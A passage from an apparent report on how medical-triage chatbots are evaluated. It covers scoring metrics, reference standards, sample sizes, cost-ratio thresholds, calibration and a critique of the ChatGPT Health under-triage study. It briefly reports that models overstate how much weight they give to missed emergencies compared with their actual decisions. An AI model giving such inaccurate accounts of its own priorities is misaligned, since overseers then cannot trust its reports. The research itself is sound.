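| F1 for review within 24 to 48 hours | 0.336 | 0.307 |
| F1 for emergency care | 0.379 | 0.451 |
| Emergencies caught | 11 of 26 (42%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

Llama has the higher macro-F1 because it is better at the milder levels, but it caught 11 emergencies while GPT-4o-mini caught 16. Based on the published scores, Llama must have labelled about 32 messages as emergencies, and GPT-4o-mini about 45. Llama assigned all 15 emergencies it missed to review within 24 to 48 hours, so here too the model tended to rate urgency one level too low.

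With only 26 emergencies, the difference between 11 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The two measures also don't have to conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.475, and caught 17 emergencies.

Macro-F1 can also improve a great deal with little change in the most dangerous errors. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, a different prompt raised the macro-F1 of Mistral Large 3 from 43.2 to 60.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Among patients who needed some professional care, the share the model failed to direct to a professional fell from 47.3% to 7.5%, while the share of other patients it sent for unnecessary care rose from 16.3% to 43.1%. But the share of urgent cases it missed fell only from 25.5% to 21.6%.

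### Who decides the right answer?

All these measures compare a model's answer with a reference standard, but *Pediatric emergency triage systems* notes that there is no gold standard for how urgent a patient's condition really was. Researchers rely instead on expert judgement or on substitutes such as admission to intensive care, resource use or death.

**Clinician panels.** Experts can judge a case on the facts available when the patient asked for help. Cai and colleagues had two urologists set the right level for each vignette before anyone looked at the chatbots' answers, and a third settled their disagreements. But a panel has to pick one answer even when two are defensible, and another panel might pick differently. High agreement between raters doesn't always show that the panel's answers are right. The two urologists agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.991) when they sorted the chatbots'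 replies into the three levels, which shows only that it was clear what each reply recommended.

Results also depend on the rules given to the raters. Zhou and Li told theirs to choose the more urgent of two neighbouring levels when a message was ambiguous. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a careful doctor might have given the same advice as the model on some of the messages counted as "under-triaged".

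Some "expert" labels were also not set by a panel of clinicians. One author set all the reference levels for *IyàwóBench*. He also founded the company behind the triage software that supplied the visit statistics, and the software runs on Claude Sonnet, the top-ranked model. In the study of patient messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the 300 labels, and two researchers who were not clinicians reviewed them and changed 114. Seeing the draft may have led them to keep some of the other 186, which could favour models that reason similarly, such as Claude Haiku.

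Hospitals have millions of triage levels recorded by nurses who saw the patients, and Zhu and colleagues score their models against these. But a model that copied every nurse's decision would get a perfect score even though it repeated their mistakes. If a model had assigned level 2 to one of the Kaiser Permanente stroke patients whom a nurse had put at level 4, it would have been right, but it would have been marked as over-triaging by two levels. A model could also improve its score by learning the nurses' bias against Black patients.

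Triage can be judged by what happened to the patient afterwards. This seems more objective and can reveal a nurse's mistake, but hindsight can also make a sound decision look wrong. Sax and colleagues found that among level 3 patients who later needed one of the more critical drugs, about half of the cases involved concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have had normal blood sugar when they arrived and become ill while they waited.

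Treatment can also hide an emergency. A woman with a severe allergic reaction might come to hospital, get adrenaline within minutes and go home that evening. If a researcher defines an emergency as a death or an admission to intensive care, her case doesn't count as one, and a model's advice to go to hospital counts as a false alarm, even though she did well because she went.

Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in *The early warning paradox*, using records from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of serious bleeding, which doctors can treat, but it predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance. Age, which nobody can treat, was a much better predictor. A hospital that used these results to prioritise patients would pay less attention to those who were bleeding and more to the oldest. A triage model that learns from deaths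 could make the same mistake, becoming good at finding patients who will die regardless of care but poor at finding those whom prompt care would save.

Sax and colleagues reduce this problem by counting the treatment a patient received, which would include the woman's adrenaline. However, treatment depends partly on the triage decision. For example, a patient may get more tests because she was assigned a more urgent level. Treatment also depends on the doctor. Sax and colleagues cite earlier research in which emergency physicians differed as much as twofold in how often they used resources and admitted patients.

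### How many emergencies does a test need?

A model that misses no emergencies in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula:

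upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when there are more than about 30 cases. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to Hanley.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
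| 300 | 1.0% |

Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies therefore takes about 300 emergencies with no misses, or more than 470 with one miss. In the example with 20 emergencies per 1,000 users, a researcher would need to follow about 15,000 users to see 300 emergencies, which explains why so many studies use vignettes. Gabriel and colleagues put the upper limit for their 100 emergencies at 3.6% instead of 3.0% because they used a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

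Some common statistical methods fail when there are no misses. Zhou and Li found that none of their four leading models placed an emergency two or more levels too low. They calculated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results. Every sample drawn from 26 successes contains only successes, so the confidence interval was 0% to 0%. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 10.9%. Zhou and Li warn against treating the zero as a guarantee of safety.

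### Thirty versions of one patient are not thirty patients

The 3/n rule requires independent cases. Researchers often write a few vignettes and vary each one, for example by changing the patient's sex, the order of the symptoms or a relative's opinion. This is a good way to test whether those details affect the advice, but the variants aren't independent. If a model recognises a thunderclap headache as an emergency in a 45-year-old woman, it will probably recognise it in a 50-year-old man too, and if it misses the first, it will often miss the second.

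*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating uncertainty from groups of related questions when a test contains them. If all the answers in a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. For cases in between, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each case and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to versions of the same case. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. This correction is approximate, but it shows how much repeated cases can exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a researcher writes ten emergencies, makes 30 versions of each, and the model gets all 300 right.

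| Correlation between versions (ρ) | Effective number of emergencies | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

In the urology study, the chatbots gave 900 answers and got 802 right, or 89.1%. If all 900 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 91%. Cai and colleagues instead resampled the 50 vignettes, keeping all 18 answers to each one together, and got an interval of 83.0% to 94.4%. This is almost three times as wide, and about what 115 independent answers would give. Asking the same question three times can show whether a chatbot changes its advice, but it doesn't increase the number of patients in the sample.

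Clustering matters just as much when a model does badly, since one vignette that it always gets wrong can account for dozens of misses. The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from many versions of only four vignettes. Adding more versions doesn't solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the versions of each of the ten emergencies from 30 to 60 raises the effective sample from 77 to 87, and it can't exceed 100 however many versions are added.

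## How should a missed emergency be weighed against a false alarm?

In the example of 1,000 chatbot users, Model B caught nine more emergencies than Model A but raised 147 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is.

A triage decision depends on a factual estimate of how likely the patient is to have an emergency. It also depends on a value judgement about how much worse it is to keep a patient with an emergency at home than to send one without an emergency to hospital. Two doctors can agree that a headache has a 5% chance of being a brain bleed and still give different advice if they weigh the two errors differently.

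### The referral threshold

Let p be the probability of an emergency. Keeping the patient at home is a mistake with probability p, and sending her in is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Sending her in therefore has the lower expected cost when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Dividing both sides by C(false alarm) leaves only the cost ratio R, which is how many false alarms one missed emergency is worth:

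p × R > 1 − p

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + R) > 1, so the rule is

refer when p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. It depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to the harm of a stroke.

| Cost ratio R | Referral threshold | Advice at a 5% chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | Stay at home |
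| 1 | 50% | Stay at home |
| 5 | 16.7% | Stay at home |
| 10 | 9.1% | Stay at home |
| 20 | 4.8% | Emergency department |
| 100 | 1.0% | Emergency department |

For this patient the advice changes at R = 19. We can also use the rule to infer R from a doctor's decisions. About 7.3% of the UK patients with thunderclap headaches had a bleed, so a doctor who sends in everyone with that risk is acting as though a missed bleed is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

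The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into clinical medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. B/H plays the same role as R. In this formula, the harm of a miss is the benefit the patient loses by not being treated, which can be small even when her illness is terrible, for example if no hospital could help her. R should therefore differ between diseases, and using a single R for all emergencies is a simplification.

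In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of ordering a test. They derived two thresholds. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the higher one, and test in between. For a chatbot, the simplest test is another question. According to a National Academies Press account of the model, a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. In the example of 100 headaches, asking about the warning sign changed the chance of a bleed from 5% to either one in seven or zero. At R = 10, the answer determines whether the patient goes to hospital, but at R = 5 she would stay at home either way, so there would be no point in asking.

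Many triage scales also have a middle option, such as seeing a doctor tomorrow. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, an unneeded appointment does 0.2, and waiting until tomorrow in an emergency does half the harm of a complete miss.

| Advice | Cost if it is an emergency | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| See a doctor tomorrow | 10 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
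| Emergency department now | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, the appointment is the best choice. But for a brain bleed, waiting a day may be almost as harmful as staying at home. If the loss from waiting during an emergency is 18 instead of 10, the appointment's expected loss rises to 1.09, the worst of the three options. At that value, the appointment is never the best choice, however likely an emergency is. A middle option can carry most of the danger of staying at home and some of the trouble of going out, even if it looks like a sensible compromise.

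### Comparing whole programs

The same arithmetic can rank models, with R as the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed emergency. Model A missed 10 emergencies and raised 49 false alarms, for a weighted total of 10R + 49. Model B missed one emergency and raised 196 false alarms, for a total of R + 196. Model B is better when 9R exceeds 147, which means R is above about 16.

| Cost ratio R | Lowest total cost |
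|---|---|
| Below 4.9 | Send nobody |
| 4.9 to 16.3 | Model A |
| 16.3 to 784 | Model B |
| Above 784 | Send everyone |

These limits also depend on how common emergencies are. If half of the 1,000 users had an emergency, Model B would overtake Model A at an R of only 0.33.

Ambulance services face this choice when they pick a checklist for deciding which injured patients should go straight to a major trauma centre. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, compared 22 such checklists in four English regions, where about 3.1% of the injured patients had major trauma. They used a measure called net benefit:

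net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold

The odds at the threshold equal 1/R, so the formula adds 1 for each caught emergency and subtracts 1/R for each false alarm. Four checklists were each the best available at some balance of sensitivity and specificity. Based on their published figures, the one that scores highest at R = 8 catches 37% of major trauma with a specificity of 95%. At R = 40, the highest scorer catches 72% with a specificity of 76%. Both fall far short of the 95% sensitivity that a committee of the American College of Surgeons recommends. Economic evaluations, however, have consistently favoured high specificity.

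Gabriel and Olawuyi tried something similar with the three language models in their Nigerian test, using a separate penalty for each kind of error. They reported a different winning model under each of three sets of penalties, but one of these results doesn't follow from the penalties they printed. They reported Llama 3.3 70B as the winner in their "balanced" setting, where the penalty is 20 for keeping an emergency at the health centre and 2 for sending a refer-today patient to hospital immediately. Applied to the models' answers, these penalties average 0.91 to 1.00 per patient for Llama and 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Claude should have won. In the setting with the highest penalty for missed emergencies, a program that sent everyone to hospital immediately beat all three models. With a high enough R, such a program will beat any model that ever misses an emergency.

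### The ROC curve

A model that estimates each patient's probability of having an emergency can be used with many different thresholds. Suppose it estimates 40% and 30% for two patients with emergencies, and 20%, 10% and 5% for three patients without.

| Threshold | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 35% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 15% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
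| 3% | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these results, with the share of emergencies caught on the vertical axis and the share of other patients sent in unnecessarily on the horizontal. Lowering the threshold moves the model up and to the right along its curve. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) advised physicians to choose a test's cutoff to suit their goals, such as limiting harm to health or saving money.

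The area under the curve summarises how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with an emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model in the table has an area of 1, yet at a threshold of 50% it misses both emergencies. Halving all its estimates wouldn't change the area, because the ranking would stay the same. A model can therefore have an excellent ROC curve and still give dangerous advice if its threshold is wrong.

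### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that something like this happened with ChatGPT Health. The team, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reused the vignettes from the test in which the product under-triaged about half of the emergencies.

Each model received two questions about each case, in separate conversations. The first was how probable it was that the patient needed emergency care now, with no mention of costs. The second was whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Each model then received the second question again with seven cost ratios, from 1:100, where a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, to 100:1. At 10:1, for example, the prompt gave a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model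 to minimise the expected cost.

The team tested two models from each of three developers: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning (how much it works through a problem before answering), for a total of 18 configurations. The team could estimate the R a model was acting on by comparing its decisions with its own probabilities. If a model refers most patients whose chance of an emergency it puts above 10%, and few of the others, it is behaving as though R is about 9. A single threshold of this kind generally matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

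The main set had 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. An expanded set had 1,248 cases, 640 of them emergencies, but in 448 of those emergencies the physicians weren't sure whether the patient needed the emergency department or could see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. With high reasoning, the models had areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.99 on the main set and 0.88 to 0.94 on the expanded set.

The models' decisions differed much more than their rankings. On the main set, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. When given no stated priority, the other model families that Yamin and colleagues compared with it caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. The R that models acted on by default also varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model.

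Stating a priority usually moved the decisions in the right direction. When the team told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. On the expanded set, it rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported under-triage reflects "an implicit preference against over-referral", not just an inability to recognise emergencies.

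### Was it really a matter of priorities?

Their results do show that models with similar rankings can give very different advice. *AcuityBench* (2026), another test of how well models judge urgency, found a similar difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of under-triage but a fairly high rate of over-triage, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate of over-triage but under-triaged more patients.

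The case is weaker for ChatGPT Health itself. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that all 64 emergencies in the main set are versions of two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). An area under the curve of 0.99 on that set means that a model almost always ranked those two scenarios above milder ones, which is little evidence of how well it would recognise other emergencies. The areas are lower on the expanded set, which covers many more scenarios, but its disputed cases would also make it harder to separate emergencies cleanly from milder cases.

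Even on the main set, a badly placed threshold can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's result. At the same rate of false alarms, using GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies. The product's result therefore fell below the model's curve, and changing R only moves a model along its curve. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the product may not have followed a single consistent priority.

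The improvement from prompting raises a similar problem. Lowering a threshold to catch more emergencies normally adds false alarms, but on the main set GPT-5-mini caught more without adding any. This looks more like a move towards the curve than along it. The prompt may also have helped by telling the model that it had training in decision analysis and should consider the probabilities. The 1:1 prompt contains the same instruction without favouring safety, so comparing its results with the unprompted answers would help separate the two effects.

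The default priorities are also hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion. Across all the configurations, including GPT-5-mini's, the estimated defaults ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of avoiding missed emergencies. If GPT-5-mini has that default, it can't explain why a product built on the model favoured avoiding false alarms.

Something about the product or the test must have made a difference. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test. The questions also differed. ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels of urgency, and in all its missed emergencies it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Yamin and colleagues allowed only a yes or no on whether the patient should go. A model that would have chosen the 24-to-48-hour option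 may well say yes when the only alternative is no.

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it misjudged the patient's condition. In the asthma case, it identified her slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but in some versions described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now". That description assesses how ill she was without considering unnecessary hospital visits. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these suggest that underestimating how quickly an asthma attack can get worse would explain many of the misses at least as well as a hidden preference for avoiding unnecessary visits.

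The probability question also has a problem, because it asked whether the patient "genuinely" needed emergency care. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the cost, and the word "need" makes that easy to do. Most doctors would say that a woman with a thunderclap headache certainly needs to go to hospital, even though she probably has no bleed. If a model answered 95%, that figure would already include the danger of a bleed, and applying a cost ratio to it would count the danger again.

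### How well do models follow a stated priority?

Telling a model how much worse one error is than the other doesn't always change its decisions enough. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to them with reasoning off. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100:1. Giving the models a probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results.

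An earlier study of diagnosis, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found that models could even move the wrong way. GPT-5 did so in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The models also generally overstated how much weight they gave to misses when the team asked for their cost ratios. With minimal reasoning, the ratios GPT-5 reported matched only 24.2% of its decisions, while the ratios the team estimated from its behaviour matched 82.2%. A hospital that wants to know a model's R therefore has to measure it from the model's decisions rather than ask the model for it.

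The earlier study also casts some doubt on how cleanly a prompt can separate probabilities from priorities, though the two are distinct in theory. Giving a model the true probability of disease changed how heavily it appeared to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

### Calibration and local thresholds

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + R) works only if the probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of an emergency, about 20% have one. Suppose a poorly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% chance, but only five have an emergency. At R = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, so all 100 would be sent in, resulting in 95 false alarms. Keeping them all at home would result in five misses, which are equivalent to 50 false alarms.

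Yamin and colleagues checked calibration by sorting each model's estimates into ten ranges and comparing the average estimate in each range with the actual share of emergencies. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each range. Most of the models were poorly calibrated. But this result is hard to interpret because the case mix was artificial, with emergencies making up 11% of the main set and 51% of the expanded one. A model whose estimates were right for ordinary chatbot users, few of whom have an emergency, might look poorly calibrated on either set.

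A hospital can compensate for poor calibration by setting the threshold from its own cases. Yamin and colleagues propose a method in which clinicians review a sample of local patients, decide which ones had an emergency, and choose R. A computer then tries every threshold on the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the lowest total of false alarms plus R times the misses. Among the five patients in the ROC example, the formula's threshold at R = 5 is 16.7%, which would catch both emergencies but also raise a false alarm for the patient with an estimate of 20%. Trying every threshold would show that 25% catches both emergencies with no false alarms.

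The hospital can apply this threshold outside the model, so the model only has to estimate a probability and doesn't need to follow an instruction about how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. But the method can't improve a poor ranking, and the hospital would have to repeat the exercise if its patients or the model changed.

The reviewed sample also has to resemble the patients the model will triage. If clinicians add emergencies to make the review more efficient, misses will count for too much and the chosen threshold will usually be too low, unless the hospital corrects for the added cases. Without them, the sample may contain too few emergencies to set the threshold reliably. If 2% of patients have an emergency, a review of 500 cases will include about ten, and the threshold may depend on the one or two with the lowest estimates.

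### Who should choose the cost ratio?

Doctors disagree widely about R, even for a single disease. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues asked 313 Dutch family doctors how many unnecessary referrals they would accept for each patient with a heart attack or a closely related condition (*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, 2018). The most common answer was 10 to 25, chosen by 26.4% of the doctors. Another 21.1% chose 5 to 10, and 19.2% chose 25 to 50.

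For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% of these doctors also said the maximum acceptable risk of missing a case was between 0.1% and 1%. Harskamp and colleagues point out that a doctor relying on clinical judgement alone could get below 1% only by referring almost everyone, which would mean far more unnecessary referrals than most of these doctors would accept.

Emergency departments commonly aim for a miss rate below 1% among the chest pain patients they classify as low-risk, according to *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*. For a patient whose own risk is exactly 1%, further care is worthwhile only if R is above 99. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the family doctors' answers, because they give the number of unnecessary referrals per case averaged over everyone referred, while R applies to the borderline patient. Still, the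 two standards would lead to very different advice for many people with chest pain.

Physicians in different countries can also weigh the two errors differently. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports how 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh weighed the harm of failing to treat a patient with tuberculosis against the harm of treating someone who didn't have it. The typical weights were 9 to 1 in India, 9 to 5 in Pakistan and 8 to 4.5 in Bangladesh. These weights imply treating when the probability of tuberculosis is above about 10% in India and 36% in the other two countries. The physicians largely agreed about the harm of a missed case but not about the harm of unnecessary treatment.

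Patients may want a higher R than professionals do. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel cancer scan, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The typical patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, and the typical professional 1,250. But 4,250 was the highest number on offer, and 27 of the 72 patients accepted it even after a reminder of the harms. Some may have been rejecting the idea of a trade-off. Cancer screening also differs from triage, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact numbers.

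People disagree partly because a missed emergency harms almost only the patient, while an unnecessary visit also lengthens the queue for other people. Staff see that queue every day. In *Implementation of digital remote postoperative monitoring in routine practice*, a study of checking surgical wounds remotely, one staff member predicted that a service bringing in four patients a day, none with an infection, would shut down within a week. A payer, such as an insurer or a national health service, also has to consider what else the money could buy.

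Two patients can also reasonably choose differently. Someone who lives three hours from a hospital and would lose a day's pay by going has good reason to avoid a false alarm. But a miss would also harm her more, because help is three hours away if she stays home and gets worse. Distance alone doesn't determine whether her R should be higher or lower than that of someone who lives next door to the hospital.

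Harskamp and colleagues argue that science can't determine the right ratio and that people outside medicine should help choose it. In practice, software developers often make the choice. *CRS-Triage* (2026) describes a triage program, tested on hospital records, that was trained with a heavier penalty for under-triage than for over-triage. With equal penalties, the under-triage rate rose from 9.6% to 13.0%, although macro-F1 improved slightly. The developers chose a ratio of 3 because it gave a practical balance in their tests. That is a reasonable way to tune a program, but it doesn't establish how much worse a miss is for patients than a false alarm.

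For a hospital system that nurses supervise, clinicians and managers can choose R together, ideally with patients, and revise it if the department becomes overcrowded. A public chatbot has no such group to set R for each conversation. Yamin and colleagues recommend that it either ask about the user's priorities or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. Asking would respect the differences between patients, but someone with sudden chest pain is in a poor position to choose R. Even in the scan study, where patients weren't rushed and an interviewer could explain the choices, three of the 75 couldn't complete the task. Most users will probably get the default, so the developer should publish it and test whether the chatbot follows it.

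## Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies comes from a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The product gave 64 answers about patients who needed the emergency department, and 33 of them (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. But those 64 answers covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack (88%) and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis (16%), and the 52% is the average of these two rates.

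OpenAI and several research teams have since disagreed about how much of this result is due to the product and how much to the choice of cases and the question format.

### How the test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, started testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

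Each vignette had 16 variants, which covered every combination of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport made it harder to get care. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, in a new conversation, which gave 960 answers.

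Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. They settled on one level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

The prompt looked more like a form than a message from a worried patient. It listed the details under headings and told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message. The reply had to contain an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence score. Even if ChatGPT Health would normally have asked a question, it had to pick a letter.

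These are the results for the vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

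ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It never sent patients who could stay at home to the emergency department, but 83 of its answers for these patients (64.8%) told them to see a doctor. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounted for 31 of the 83. The physicians' answer was to monitor the bleeding at home, but many doctors would want to see that patient, so the 64.8% partly reflects a strict standard.

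Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product tends towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because very mild and very serious cases are rare in its training data. This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it at the emergency end comes from two scenarios.

### Where the 52% comes from

The patient with asthma is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. They have used a rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. In the version with test results, their blood oxygen is 93% to 94%, they can breathe out at only 62% of their usual best speed, and the carbon dioxide in their blood is slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring.

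ChatGPT Health identified this sign but discounted it, in one answer because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Several answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Losing that ability is a late sign, so waiting for it before seeking emergency care delays treatment too long.

The other patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is very thirsty, nauseated and urinating a lot. These are symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, which hospitals treat with insulin and fluids. When the prompt included only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. When it also included blood tests that confirmed the diagnosis, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 5 of 16 answers. Those 5 answers identified the condition and warned that it could get worse, but described normal results, such as the potassium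 level, as reassuring.

| Scenario | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The last row comes from an extra test on 27 January, which Ramaswamy and colleagues ran after a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, to the emergency department. But OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests.

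Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the product recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The results fit that conclusion, but two scenarios aren't enough to establish it. The asthma and diabetes cases were also milder than the textbook ones when the product was asked about them.

Including the extra emergencies lowers the share missed from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers picked.

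Some public accounts left out these details. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to hospital, but 27 of 32 answers did. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) put the tool's users at about 40 million a day. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), published the day after the launch, had given that figure as the number of people who ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health. Multiplying 40 million by 52% wouldn't show how many people the tool fails each day, because the 40 million aren't the tool's users and the 52% applies only to emergencies.

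### A friend's opinion and a blood test

Most of the comments from other people were reassuring, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", but some raised a false alarm. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a comment and 8 of 240 without one. After adjustment for differences between vignettes, the odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high with a comment (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

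The study's abstract describes this as the effect of friends and family playing symptoms down, with most shifts towards less urgent care. That majority was slim, at 21 of 40 shifts. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. Among patients who clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (15 of 112 answers) than without one (20 of 112), but the difference could be due to chance.

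The same comments had a much more dangerous effect on another model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without test results. It recommended the emergency department in all eight variants without a comment, but in only one of the eight with a comment. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

Test results raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from patients who could stay at home. It over-triaged 95.3% of them without test results and 34.4% with them. For example, it advised a 24-year-old with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms, but in none once the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count.

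When test results were included, under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%. The increase could be due to chance, and all of it comes from the five answers about ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health may have given less weight to abnormal results because others were normal, but under-triage fell slightly in the asthma answers.

Obstacles such as a lack of insurance made no clear difference. Race and sex didn't either, but the test was too small to rule out an important effect. Among patients who needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with a rate from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. Four of the five ketoacidosis misses involved a Black patient, but five misses are too few to interpret.

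### The crisis banner

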